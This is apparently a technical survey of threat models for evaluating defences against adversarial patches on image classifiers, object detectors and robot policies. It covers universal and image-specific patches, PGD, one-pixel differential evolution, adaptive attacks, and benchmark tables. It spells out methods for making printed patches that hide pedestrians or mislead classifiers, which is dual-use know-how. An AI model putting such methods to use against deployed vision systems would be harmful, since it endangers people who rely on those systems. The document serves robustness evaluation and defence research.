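# Threat models in adversarial-patch evaluation: white-box, adaptive and black-box attacks

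## Adversarial patches, the defences against them, and what a threat model specifies

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker may set to any valid value to make a vision model fail. Many patches still work when printed, so an attacker can stick one on an object or leave it in view of the camera without editing the image file. In the best-known demonstration, VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

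A patch defence is a change to a vision system's preprocessing, training or architecture that is meant to keep the system correct when a patch is present. Researchers mostly measure a defence by attacking it and counting the images that the system still gets right. The count depends heavily on the attacker they choose, so two papers can report very different robustness for the same defence without either having made a mistake. A threat model specifies the chosen attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and what the attacker may change.

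### Universal and image-specific patches

Physical attacks on vision models are older than the patch. Researchers had already fooled face recognition with patterned glasses and sign classifiers with stickers on stop signs, but each of those attacks belonged to one face or one kind of object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed that tie. They defined an operator A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t (a rotation, say, or a change of scale) to a patch p and pastes the result over an image x at location l. Then they used gradient descent to look for the patch

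$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where ŷ is the class the attacker wants the model to output. The average runs over many images, positions and transformations, so the finished patch does not depend on any one background and works in scenes the attacker has never seen. Such a patch is universal. One person can make it and anyone can print it.

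The same paper already compared attackers with different knowledge. Brown and colleagues trained one patch jointly on five ImageNet classifiers and tested it on the same five. They trained another on four classifiers and tested it on a held-out fifth. They also tried a patch on a third-party phone app, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, focused more on how little of the image an attacker needs than on printing. Their square patch measured 42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image, about 2% of the area, and sat near a corner to avoid covering the main object. In a first experiment, they optimised each patch for one image and one position. The classifier, Inception v3, no longer predicted the original class in 98% of the configurations and ranked the attacker's chosen class first in 91%. Shifting one of these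 patches by a single pixel brought the original class back with high confidence. Such a patch would be useless as a sticker, but it still shows that a failure exists, which is enough for a worst-case test.

Karmon and colleagues also made universal patches by drawing a random image and a random position at each optimisation step. They tested two versions on the same 100 images. Patches whose pixel values could go beyond the range of a real image changed the classifier's prediction from the original class every time, while patches restricted to that range did so 78.9% of the time. Only the restricted version is a patch in the strict sense. The 21-point gap comes from this single restriction in the threat model.

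The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues thought a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues computed the pixel changes that would undo the misclassification and found that they fell at least as much outside the patch as inside it, and in some cases hardly inside it at all. The question matters in practice because some defences search for the patch where the network's gradients are largest.

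### What the attacker is trying to achieve

An attack on a classifier aims to make it output either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific wrong label that the attacker picks (a targeted attack). Object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find, can fail in more ways. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object such as a pedestrian, from appearing attacks, which make it mistake the patch for an object. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) calls these vanishing and fabrication attacks, and adds attacks that leave the box in place but change its label.

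The attacker's goal affects the difficulty of the attack and therefore the score. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so a defence can look better against targeted attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) conclude that attackers show more by succeeding with targeted attacks, while defenders show more by resisting untargeted ones.

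The newest attacks target robots. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) optimises a single physical patch across several manipulation tasks and reports strong effects on five robot control policies, with transfer to policies whose internals the attack did not use. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to steer the robot towards an action the attacker chooses whenever the patch is in view.

### Worst-case robust accuracy and its two bounds

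For a classifier under untargeted attack, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, write down the quantity that a robustness test tries to estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\ \min_{p \in P,\ l \in L}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x,p,l)) = y\big]$$

x is an image from the distribution X, and y is its correct label. P is the set of permitted patches, for instance every way of filling a square of fixed size with values between 0 and 1, and L is the set of permitted positions. The function A pastes patch p onto x at position l. The classifier f must be the whole defended system, including preprocessing. The bracket 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a single successful patch at a single position sets an image's score to 0. The expectation E averages these scores over images, which gives the share of images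 that f classifies correctly under every permitted patch and position.

Exhaustive search is infeasible because a 42×42 square fits into a 299×299 image at 258² = 66,564 positions, and the attacker chooses 5,292 colour values at each one. Gradient search is faster, but f is not convex, so the search can stop at a patch that fails even though a better one exists.

An attack therefore gives an upper bound. Suppose that for each image x the search returns some patch p′ and position l′. The minimum over all patches and positions can't be larger than the value at this one pair, so

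$$\min_{p,l}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x,p,l)) = y\big]\ \le\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x,p',l')) = y\big]$$

and averaging over images keeps the inequality. If the attack spoils an image, that image is not robust. If the attack fails, either no patch works or the search missed one, and the score counts the image as correct in both cases. The bound can be very loose. Chiang and colleagues attacked a classifier behind a smoothing defence and measured 78% accuracy when the attack ignored the smoothing, then 14% when it took the smoothing into account. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the same number, and the first says almost nothing about it.

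A proof works from the other side. A certified method issues a certificate for an image only if it can show that every patch in P at every position in L leaves the answer correct. Such an image must score 1 in the formula. An image without a certificate may be robust anyway, because the method of proof can be too coarse to show it. The share of certified images is thus a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under any particular attack}$$

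Suppose a test set has 100 images, proofs guarantee correct answers under attack on 40 of them, and the system gets 35 wrong under the best attack so far. Robust accuracy on that set is between 40% and 65%, and only a better proof or a better attack can narrow the range.

The chain holds only if the attack stays inside the set of patches and positions that the proof covers. An attack that uses only part of the set still gives a valid upper bound. Chiang and colleagues, for example, restricted their attacker to the corners of the image and still broke the defences they tried. The patches in *LaVAN* with out-of-range pixel values lie outside the set, so attacks with them give no valid upper bound here.

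Universal patches also fit into this scheme. In the formula the minimum stands inside the expectation, so the attacker may choose a fresh patch for every image. An attacker with a universal patch must choose one p for all images, which moves that choice outside:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\cdot\,\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \min_{p}\big[\,\cdot\,\big]$$

Accuracy under the best universal patch is therefore at least as high as accuracy under the best image-specific ones, and usually higher. Random placement raises accuracy further, because it replaces the worst position with an average one. Both choices are reasonable for a printed sticker, which is the same in every image and varies in position. But the resulting score does not apply to an attacker who can tailor the patch to the image.

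The usual measure for detectors is AP@0.5, the average precision when a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (intersection over union) is at least 0.5. As before, the result under any one attack is an upper bound on the worst-case result, so the minimum over several attacks is a tighter bound than the mean. Zheng and colleagues report both over a collection of hiding attacks. For the detector DDETR with the Zmask defence, the mean AP@0.5 is 30.73 and the minimum is 6.43.

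### The main kinds of patch defence

One family of defences locates the patch and removes it before the image reaches the model. Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, which in practice means dense, irregular detail. PatchZero repaints suspicious pixels with the mean pixel value. Digital watermarking, an early method, masks regions where the gradient of the classifier's loss is unusually large and dense. Chiang and colleagues note that it lowers accuracy on clean images by 12%.

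Other defences smooth or reconstruct the input. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) is based on the observation that neighbouring pixels differ sharply inside a patch, and it damps each pixel in proportion to that local change. Some defences belong to both families. DIFFender, for example, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to find the patch and restore what should be there.

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled patched images to the training data so that the model learns to classify them. This takes a lot of computation, because making even one effective patch requires a long optimisation. *IPG* (2025) tries to reduce the computation by updating patches continually over successive batches of images. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) points out that developers have to repeat the training for each new threat model.

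Certified methods prove the lower bound. Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defence against patches, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) later introduced one that masks the image in two rounds and works with any image classifier. The guarantee covers only the stated perturbation set, which is the set of altered images the attacker may produce. These are typically images with a single patch up to a given size.

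Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so an attacker who has the weights also has the defence. A preprocessing defence is a separate component g in front of the model f, and the deployed system computes f(g(x)). An attacker may therefore know f completely but know nothing about g, which causes most of the confusion over "white-box" results.

### The four parts of a threat model

*TAPDreamer* (2026), an attack on robots that run on world action models, gives a full statement of its threat model. The attacker aims to lower the robot's task success rate, without targeting a particular wrong action. The attacker can replace the pixels in one fixed region of the camera input with a patch whose content, position and size stay the same during deployment, but cannot change the language instructions or the policy's parameters. The attacker knows the weights and gradients of a publicly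 released visual encoder, knows how the system prepares its images, and has a few demonstration frames from one task. The attack needs no access to the components after the encoder or to their gradients. Because the attacker has white-box knowledge of the encoder but none of the components after it, neither "white-box" nor "black-box" would describe the setting.

Other sources divide a threat model differently. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list goals, capabilities and knowledge, and treat the right to query the model as a degree of knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, arranges its taxonomy of attacks by goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Access is worth listing separately because access and knowledge can vary independently. An attacker may know every weight in an open model but never get to send an image to the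 particular camera system that runs it. Another may query a commercial service a million times and learn nothing about its architecture.

A threat model should specify the permitted change just as carefully. Patch attacks can change pixels arbitrarily within a small region, norm-bounded attacks can change every pixel slightly, and one-pixel attacks can change only one pixel. Because these perturbation sets differ, robust accuracy against one is not an estimate of robust accuracy against another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the general point that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models or objectives.

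Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Athalye and colleagues likewise define the white-box setting as one where the attacker has full access to the classifier and the defence but knows only the distribution of any test-time randomness, not the values drawn.

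### Four attack settings

An attacker's knowledge of the model is distinct from their knowledge of the defence, and *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) lists the two separately. The usual scale for knowledge of the defence comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which concerned detectors of manipulated images. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the unprotected model, unaware that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and how the defenders trained it, but does not have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detector and its parameters. Researchers test patch defences in settings that combine the two kinds of knowledge with the attacker's level of access.

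| Setting | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the defence | Access to the running target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive white-box | Architecture, weights and gradients | None, or none that the attack uses | None needed |
| Adaptive white-box | Architecture, weights and gradients | Full, apart from randomness drawn at test time | None needed: the attacker runs a copy |
| Transfer (black-box) | No weights or gradients; a substitute model stands in | Anything from none to the published method | None needed while making the patch |
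| Query (black-box) | No weights or gradients | None needed, though some attackers have it | Scores or labels, up to a query budget |

The naive attacker computes gradients of f alone, while the adaptive attacker optimises against f(g(x)). If g has no usable gradient, the adaptive attacker substitutes a differentiable function that approximates it, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

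The defence column is open in the two black-box rows, and papers often leave it unspecified. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters. A transfer attacker with this knowledge could put their own version of the defence in front of the substitute model. A query attacker faces the defence whether or not they know about it, because every score or label they receive comes from the defended model.

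### The same attacker under several names

"White-box" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, which Chiang and colleagues use, the attacker knows the model and any preprocessing. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also uses the strict sense, listing the defence mechanism among the things the attacker can see.

In the loose sense of "white-box", the attacker knows the model but not the defence. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), a defence for the image-and-text model CLIP, states explicitly that its attacker has white-box access to the frozen encoder but does not know whether a defence will be applied. It uses this setting to allow comparison with earlier defences tested in the same way. That is a fair reason to include the test, but the resulting ranking covers only defences that the attacker did not try to get around. *STRAP-ViT* describes its white-box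 scenario as the strongest assumption, but gives the attacker only the victim network's architecture and parameters, plus a patch trained in advance. Zheng and colleagues call their dataset's setting "white-box" because they trained the patches on the 11 detectors under test. They run adaptive attacks as a separate experiment, so a reader who takes "white-box" in the strict sense would misread their main table.

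Other papers use different labels for this same attacker, who has full gradients of the undefended model and no knowledge of the defence. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses "gray-box" and calls the setting unrealistic. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, use "black-box", even though their attacker can use the classifier's gradients, and reserve "gray-box" for an attacker who can run the defence but not differentiate through it. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) also uses "black-box". Athalye and Carlini use "oblivious". In 2018 they complained that many papers claimed white-box security against an attacker unaware of the defence. They examined two defences published as white-box defences, and accuracy fell to 0% under both when the attack took the defence into account.

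Readers can usually tell which row of the table a result belongs to from the attack procedure, but not from the label alone. If the optimisation ran on the undefended model and the defence was applied only at evaluation, the attack was naive regardless of its label.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe what the defender knows about the attack. They call certified methods such as *PatchCleanser* "white-box" because these methods need an estimate of the patch size in advance. Their own method estimates the size from the image, assuming that the patch covers no more than a quarter of it, and they call this "black-box" because the defender knows neither the patch's size nor its position. The attacker in their definition of a certified defence may still have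 full access to the model's parameters and to the defence itself, which is a white-box attacker in the ordinary sense.

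## Choosing what the attacker may change: patches, norm-bounded noise and single pixels

Evaluators must choose the perturbation set before choosing an attack, because the attack algorithm searches within that set. Papers on patch defences sometimes also report results for norm-bounded noise or single pixels, leaving readers to decide what those results imply about patches.

### Three perturbation sets

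Let x be a colour image with values between 0 and 1, and let x′ be an altered version whose values stay in the same range. The patch set contains every image of the form

$$x' = (1-M_l)\odot x + M_l\odot p,\qquad l\in L,\ \ p\in[0,1]^{h\times w\times 3}$$

where the mask M_l equals 1 inside the patch at location l and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies value by value.

Norm-bounded attacks usually work in the L-infinity ball, which contains every x′ with

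$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

The L0 set contains every x′ that differs from x in at most k pixels, with no limit on how much those pixels change. The one-pixel attack is the case k = 1. Some papers count colour channels instead of pixels. A limit of 50 channels restricts the attacker more than a limit of 50 pixels, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sparse-RS* that the two counts define different threat models.

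### Gradient attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Close to x, the classifier's loss is roughly linear, so a small change δ raises it by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when each δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. This gives

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

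The loss then rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. Each term is tiny, but a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 of them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big)$$

Proj moves the result back into the permitted set. For the L-infinity ball, it clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.

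PGD is a search method, so it also works on patches if the attacker ignores the gradient outside the mask and drops the small ε bound. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) uses it this way inside a rectangle. A claim of robustness "to PGD" is therefore incomplete without the perturbation set. PGD suits the L0 set less well, because the attacker must also make a discrete choice of which pixels to change.

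### How the one-pixel attack searches

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions without gradients.

1. The attack draws 400 random candidates. Each consists of five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values.
2. For each candidate (the parent), it creates a child a + 0.5(b − c) from three randomly chosen members a, b and c of the population. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as they converge.
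3. It tries parent and child on the image and reads the model's class probabilities. In an untargeted attack, the one that leaves the correct class with the lower probability survives. In a targeted attack, the one that gives the target class the higher probability does.
4. It repeats this for up to 100 generations and stops early if the probability crosses a preset threshold.

Because it needs only the probabilities, this is a query attack, with a budget of about 40,000 calls per image at these settings.

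On the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 32×32-pixel images, the untargeted attack succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified images, depending on the network. On 227×227 ImageNet images, it succeeded on 16.0% against AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the same paper, Su and colleagues also report rates of 63.5% to 72.9%, but for a noisier version of CIFAR-10 and without restricting the test to correctly classified images. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) looked at 32 later studies and found that differential evolution is still the dominant method. They criticise the field for overusing toy benchmarks and for inconsistent metrics. The attack looks stronger on small images because one pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002% of a 224×224 one.

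### Which sets contain which

Changing a single pixel is a 1×1 patch attack. It is also a special case of an m×m patch attack if the attacker can place the patch anywhere and tailor it to the image, because the attacker can choose a square that contains the pixel and leave the square's other pixels unchanged. Chiang and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a proof of robustness to square patches also covers patches of any shape that fits inside the square.

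The argument fails if the patch must sit in a corner, because the attacker then cannot change a pixel in the middle. It also fails for universal patches, because a single patch cannot match the original pixel values of every image it is applied to.

Scattered pixels need not fit into a patch. Two pixels in opposite corners of the image lie in no 42×42 square. In the other direction, an m×m patch changes at most m² pixels, so

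$$\text{one pixel}\ \subset\ m\times m\ \text{patch}\ \subset\ \text{any } m^2 \text{ pixels}$$

A larger set of allowed changes gives the attacker more options, so worst-case robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the set grows. Attacks on scattered pixels are hard to withstand. Croce and colleagues needed to change only 50 pixels to make two standard ImageNet classifiers fail on more than 95% of images. A proof of robustness to changes in any 1,764 pixels would also cover every 42×42 patch, but the sparse certificates of Chiang and colleagues cover at most ten pixels. On CIFAR-10, they certified 41.6% of images against 2×2 patches and 31.2% against changes to any four pixels, though the two results used different network architectures.

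The L-infinity ball is not part of this chain. Turning a black pixel white is about 32 times the change that ε = 8/255 allows, so both patch and single-pixel attacks can make changes outside the ball. Norm-bounded noise can alter pixels on every side of the image at once, which a single small patch cannot do. The only changes that both the patch and the noise allow are faint ones within one patch-sized area.

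### How large the changes are

The L2 norm measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of squared differences, and the L1 norm as the sum of absolute differences. On a 224×224 colour image, the largest possible changes are:

| Perturbation set | Values it can change | Largest change per value | Largest L2 change | Largest L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 patch | 42² × 3 = 5,292 | 1 | √5,292 ≈ 72.7 | 5,292 |
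| L-infinity noise, ε = 8/255 | 224² × 3 = 150,528 | 0.031 | 0.0314 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2 | about 4,722 |
| One pixel | 3 | 1 | √3 ≈ 1.7 | 3 |

An attacker can reach the figures for the patch and the pixel only if the original values are all 0 or 1. On a mid-grey background, no value can move by more than 0.5, so both figures are halved.

The patch is six times as large a change as the noise when measured by the L2 norm, but the two are almost equal by the L1 norm. Neither comparison is enough to tell what a model can withstand. Noise with ε of about 48/255 could match the patch's L2 change of 72.7, but it could not turn a black pixel white.

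### What a noise or one-pixel test shows about patches

A freely placed, image-specific patch can reproduce any one-pixel change, so if a one-pixel attack succeeds on 20% of the test images, robust accuracy against such patches is at most 80%. If the one-pixel attack fails on every image, robust accuracy against patches could still be zero. The result of a noise test gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy against patches. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) similarly notes that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

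Models that are robust to noise might still tend to be robust to patches in practice. Wu and colleagues tested this early on with a classifier that recognised ten people's faces. They trained one version on L-infinity noise, raising ε in stages up to 16/255. PGD noise of 8/255 reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0%, while the noise-trained model's accuracy was 73.6%. With a patch over 5% of the image, the undefended model did better, with 80.7% accuracy against 48.3% for the noise-trained model. Noise training helped again when the patch covered 15% of the image (28.9% against 19.4%), and on traffic signs it helped even at 5% (86.9% against 75.9%). The attack used targeted patches trained on a few images and placed at random, so the patch accuracies are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the face model's reversal may partly reflect a weak attack.

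Results for object detectors are equally mixed. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared standard training, adversarial training on L-infinity noise of 4/255, and its own patch-based method. The method places a square at random inside an object's bounding box, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and perturbs the half with the largest average gradients. It then adds faint noise over the whole image. Li and colleagues optimised the attacks directly against each trained detector and measured how well it still found people. The table gives AP@0.5 for three detectors under an attack with a patch on each person, and for one detector under an attack with patterned clothing.

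| Training | Faster R-CNN, patch | Faster R-CNN, clothing | FCOS, patch | DN-DETR, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 2.4 |
| L-infinity noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 29.9 | 23.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

Noise training made two detectors more robust to patches but made FCOS much less robust. An evaluator could not have predicted from the noise results alone which detectors would improve against patches and which would get worse.

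Training on patches alone does not always work. When Li and colleagues left out the noise and the gradient-based selection, Faster R-CNN scored 35.4 against patches, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8. But training on rectangles alone worked well for Wu and colleagues. They searched for a damaging position in each image and let pixel values change by up to half their range, whereas Li and colleagues chose positions at random and capped the change at a quarter. These differences in method might explain the different results, but neither paper isolates the cause.

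A change that weakens noise attacks can leave patch attacks largely effective. Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, had looked like a possible defence against pixel-level noise. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) made 6×6 patches on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and applied them to quantised copies. For one network, the attack success rate fell only from 87.2% at 32 bits to 74.2% at 2 bits. It fell further on ImageNet, in one case from 98.1% to 52.3% at 2 bits.

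### When the other tests are still worth running

A patch test alone cannot support a claim that a defence is robust in general. The evaluator should attack each image separately with every type of change the claim covers, and count the image as robust only if it survives all the attacks. Averaging the scores across types would hide a complete failure on one of them.

A patch defence could make a model more vulnerable to noise, just as noise training made the face classifier more vulnerable to small patches. Running the same noise attack with and without the defence would show whether it does.

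One-pixel tests are useful for checking a patch attack. If a one-pixel attack makes the model misclassify an image, but a freely placed, image-specific patch attack does not, the patch search has missed a solution it was allowed to use.

Cameras add noise, so a realistic set of changes may combine a patch with ordinary image noise. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested such combinations. Patches alone reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, from 76.1% to 29.8%, and adding noise reduced accuracy further across architectures. No attacker optimised this noise, so the result concerns realistic conditions and does not measure L-infinity robustness.

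### Size, shape, location and number

An evaluator who chooses a patch attack also has to fix the number of patches and their size, shape and location, and each of these can change the result.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested patches of different sizes against FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong internal signals in the detector. At the standard size, where the patch's edge is a fifth of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, the detector scored at least 53.0 AP@0.5 with FNC and 37.3 without it. This advantage disappeared when the edges were 1.5 times as long and the patches were optimised against FNC. Every patch had 300×300 adjustable pixels, so the larger patches did not give the attacker more values to optimise.

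Zhang and colleagues then tested clothing that covers most of the body. A detector trained on L-infinity noise scored 62.7 against a pattern made for the undefended detector, but only 6.0 against a pattern made for the trained detector itself. In *PBCAT*, a detector trained the same way scored 39.6 against clothing that had to look like camouflage. Zhang and colleagues dropped that requirement, which enlarged the perturbation set.

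Defences can also fail suddenly when patches exceed the size they were built for. Wu and colleagues trained their face classifier on 100×50 rectangles, about 10% of the image. Its accuracy was 97.2% with patches covering 15% of the image, 81.2% at 20% and 24.2% at 25%. Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate larger patches more easily but protect detectors less well against them. Removing a large patch probably leaves too little of the person to detect.

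An evaluation should therefore test several patch sizes, including some larger than the one the defence was designed for. Sizes in pixels mean little without the image size. For example, the 42×42 patch from *LaVAN* would cover 3.5% of a 224×224 image instead of 2%. For detectors, the patch's size relative to the object is more informative.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured how a patch's location affects its success by pasting ready-made patches at every second pixel position across ImageNet images. One 50×50 patch fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 39% of correctly classified images when placed at random, but for 84% of them at least one position worked. Placing the same patch over the region that a separate segmentation model marked most confidently as an object raised the success rate to 46% and required no access to the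 classifier.

Optimising a separate patch at every position is usually too slow, so Wu and colleagues slide a grey rectangle over the image, keep the position where the loss is highest and run PGD only there. Their faster version ranks positions by the squared gradients inside the rectangle and tries the rectangle only at the few highest-ranked. Both shortcuts can miss the most damaging position. Random placement is still reasonable for printed stickers, but the evaluator should report that it was used.

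A defence certified against a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square, but a long strip with the same area may not fit. Chiang and colleagues trained models on squares and certified them against other shapes of roughly equal area. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for 25-pixel patches fell from 30.3% for squares to 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for rectangles, some of which contained slightly more pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. They call the transfer to other shapes surprisingly good, which fits most of their results but not the MNIST result for lines.

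**Number of patches.** An attacker with two patches can do more than an attacker with one. Proofs against a single patch do not cover two, even if the two have the same total area. The search also becomes much larger, since a 42×42 patch fits into a 224×224 image at 183² = 33,489 positions, which gives about 560 million pairs. In detection, the number may depend on the scene. Li and colleagues allow one patch per object, so a crowded street gives the attacker far more area than a picture of one pedestrian.

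## Testing with patches made without knowledge of the defence

The quickest way to test a patch defence is the naive white-box attack, which makes patches against the model without the defence, then switches the defence on to measure how much of the model's performance it restores. The attack uses the model's gradients but ignores the defence, so the same patches can test any number of defences.

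### The procedure

1. Optimise a patch on the undefended model f. For a detector, this usually means lowering its confidence in the target object, averaged over many training images and random changes such as rotation and scaling.
2. Paste the finished patch onto the test images. An image-specific attack makes a separate patch for each test image instead.
3. Run f on the test images with and without the patch.
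4. Switch on the defence g and run f(g(x)) on the same two sets of images, leaving the patch unchanged.
5. Compare the four scores.

An evaluator needs the model's scores on clean and patched images, both with and without the defence. If the patch barely harms the undefended model, a high score on patched images with the defence on is little evidence that the defence works. The two scores on clean images show how much the defence reduces performance without an attack.

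Tests should also measure how well the defended model performs its own task, because the defence that outlines patches most accurately may not be the one that best stops attacks. Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences. NAPGuard, which runs a separate patch detector, outlined patches most accurately, but NutNet, which masks whatever it cannot reconstruct as part of a clean image, had the lowest attack success rate despite only average outlines.

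The score with both patch and defence present estimates how well the system performs against existing patches, and against attackers who use known methods without suspecting a defence. It is also an upper bound on worst-case performance, but often a loose one, because the patches were not optimised against the defence.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* contains a clear example, although its attacks make small changes to whole images of handwritten digits instead of adding patches. Carlini and Wagner tested a classifier retrained with an extra class for manipulated images. It caught 98.5% of the attacks they computed on the original network. The same algorithm succeeded every time when they ran it on the retrained network, and the average L2 norm of the changes it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

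A bad score is more informative than a good one, because a defence that fails against an attacker who ignores it will also fail against an attacker who studies it. Six of the ten detection methods in that paper were significantly less effective than previously believed, even under the naive attack.

### Nine defences against the same patches

Papers on defending detectors have used different attacks, parameters and patch positions, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a common benchmark with 11 defences (nine empirical and two certified), 13 attacks and 11 detectors.

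Zheng and colleagues ran eight of the attacks on every detector, which gave 88 types of patch. The other five attacks added six more, for a total of 94. They applied each type to 1,000 images of 416×416 pixels, or 94,000 images in all. In a hiding attack, they put a patch on every labelled person.

The table shows how well the detectors found people under hiding attacks with each of the nine empirical defences. All figures are AP@0.5. The first two columns of figures are averages over the 11 detectors, and the last column is the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

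| Defence | Clean images | Mean under attack | Minimum under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adyolo | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

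The patches lowered the undefended detectors' scores by about 62 points on average. NutNet recovered roughly three-quarters of that loss and SAC about half. The mean scores of the top three defences are within a point of each other, but their minimum scores differ by up to 15 points. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live systems.

Averages over detectors hide some failures. NutNet ranked first overall, but it lowered YOLOv7's score under attack from 65.14 with no defence to 63.66, and lowered the detector's score on clean images by more than eight points. NutNet's overall rank is therefore of little use to someone who runs YOLOv7.

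Two rows are for defences that Zheng and colleagues modified or partly rebuilt. LGS (local gradients smoothing) normally damps suspicious pixels, but they changed it to fill those pixels in, as the other defences do, because smoothing did too little against most current patches. They also reconstructed parts of DIFFender because its published code was incomplete.

Zheng and colleagues call this setting both "worst-case" and "white-box", but the labels refer only to the detectors. For an undefended detector, patches trained on it are a harder test than patches made on another model. Zheng and colleagues did not optimise any of the patches in this table against a defence, so the last column gives the worst result among a fixed set of patches. A patch designed to get past the defence could lower the score further.

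### How the choice of patches changes the result

Even when the attacker never takes the defence into account, the score depends on which patches the evaluator picks.

Naturalistic patches look like ordinary pictures. GNAP and DM-NAP, the two naturalistic attacks in the benchmark, use image generators to make patches that look like dogs. They do less damage than conspicuous patches. Undefended detectors scored 73.48 against GNAP and 33.89 against AdvPatch, a patch with no constraint on its appearance. But the defences also repaired less of the damage:

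| Defence | AdvPatch | Change due to defence | GNAP | Change due to defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | – | 73.48 | – |
| SAC | 52.37 | +18.48 | 73.47 | −0.01 |
| DIFFender | 51.59 | +17.70 | 67.51 | −5.97 |
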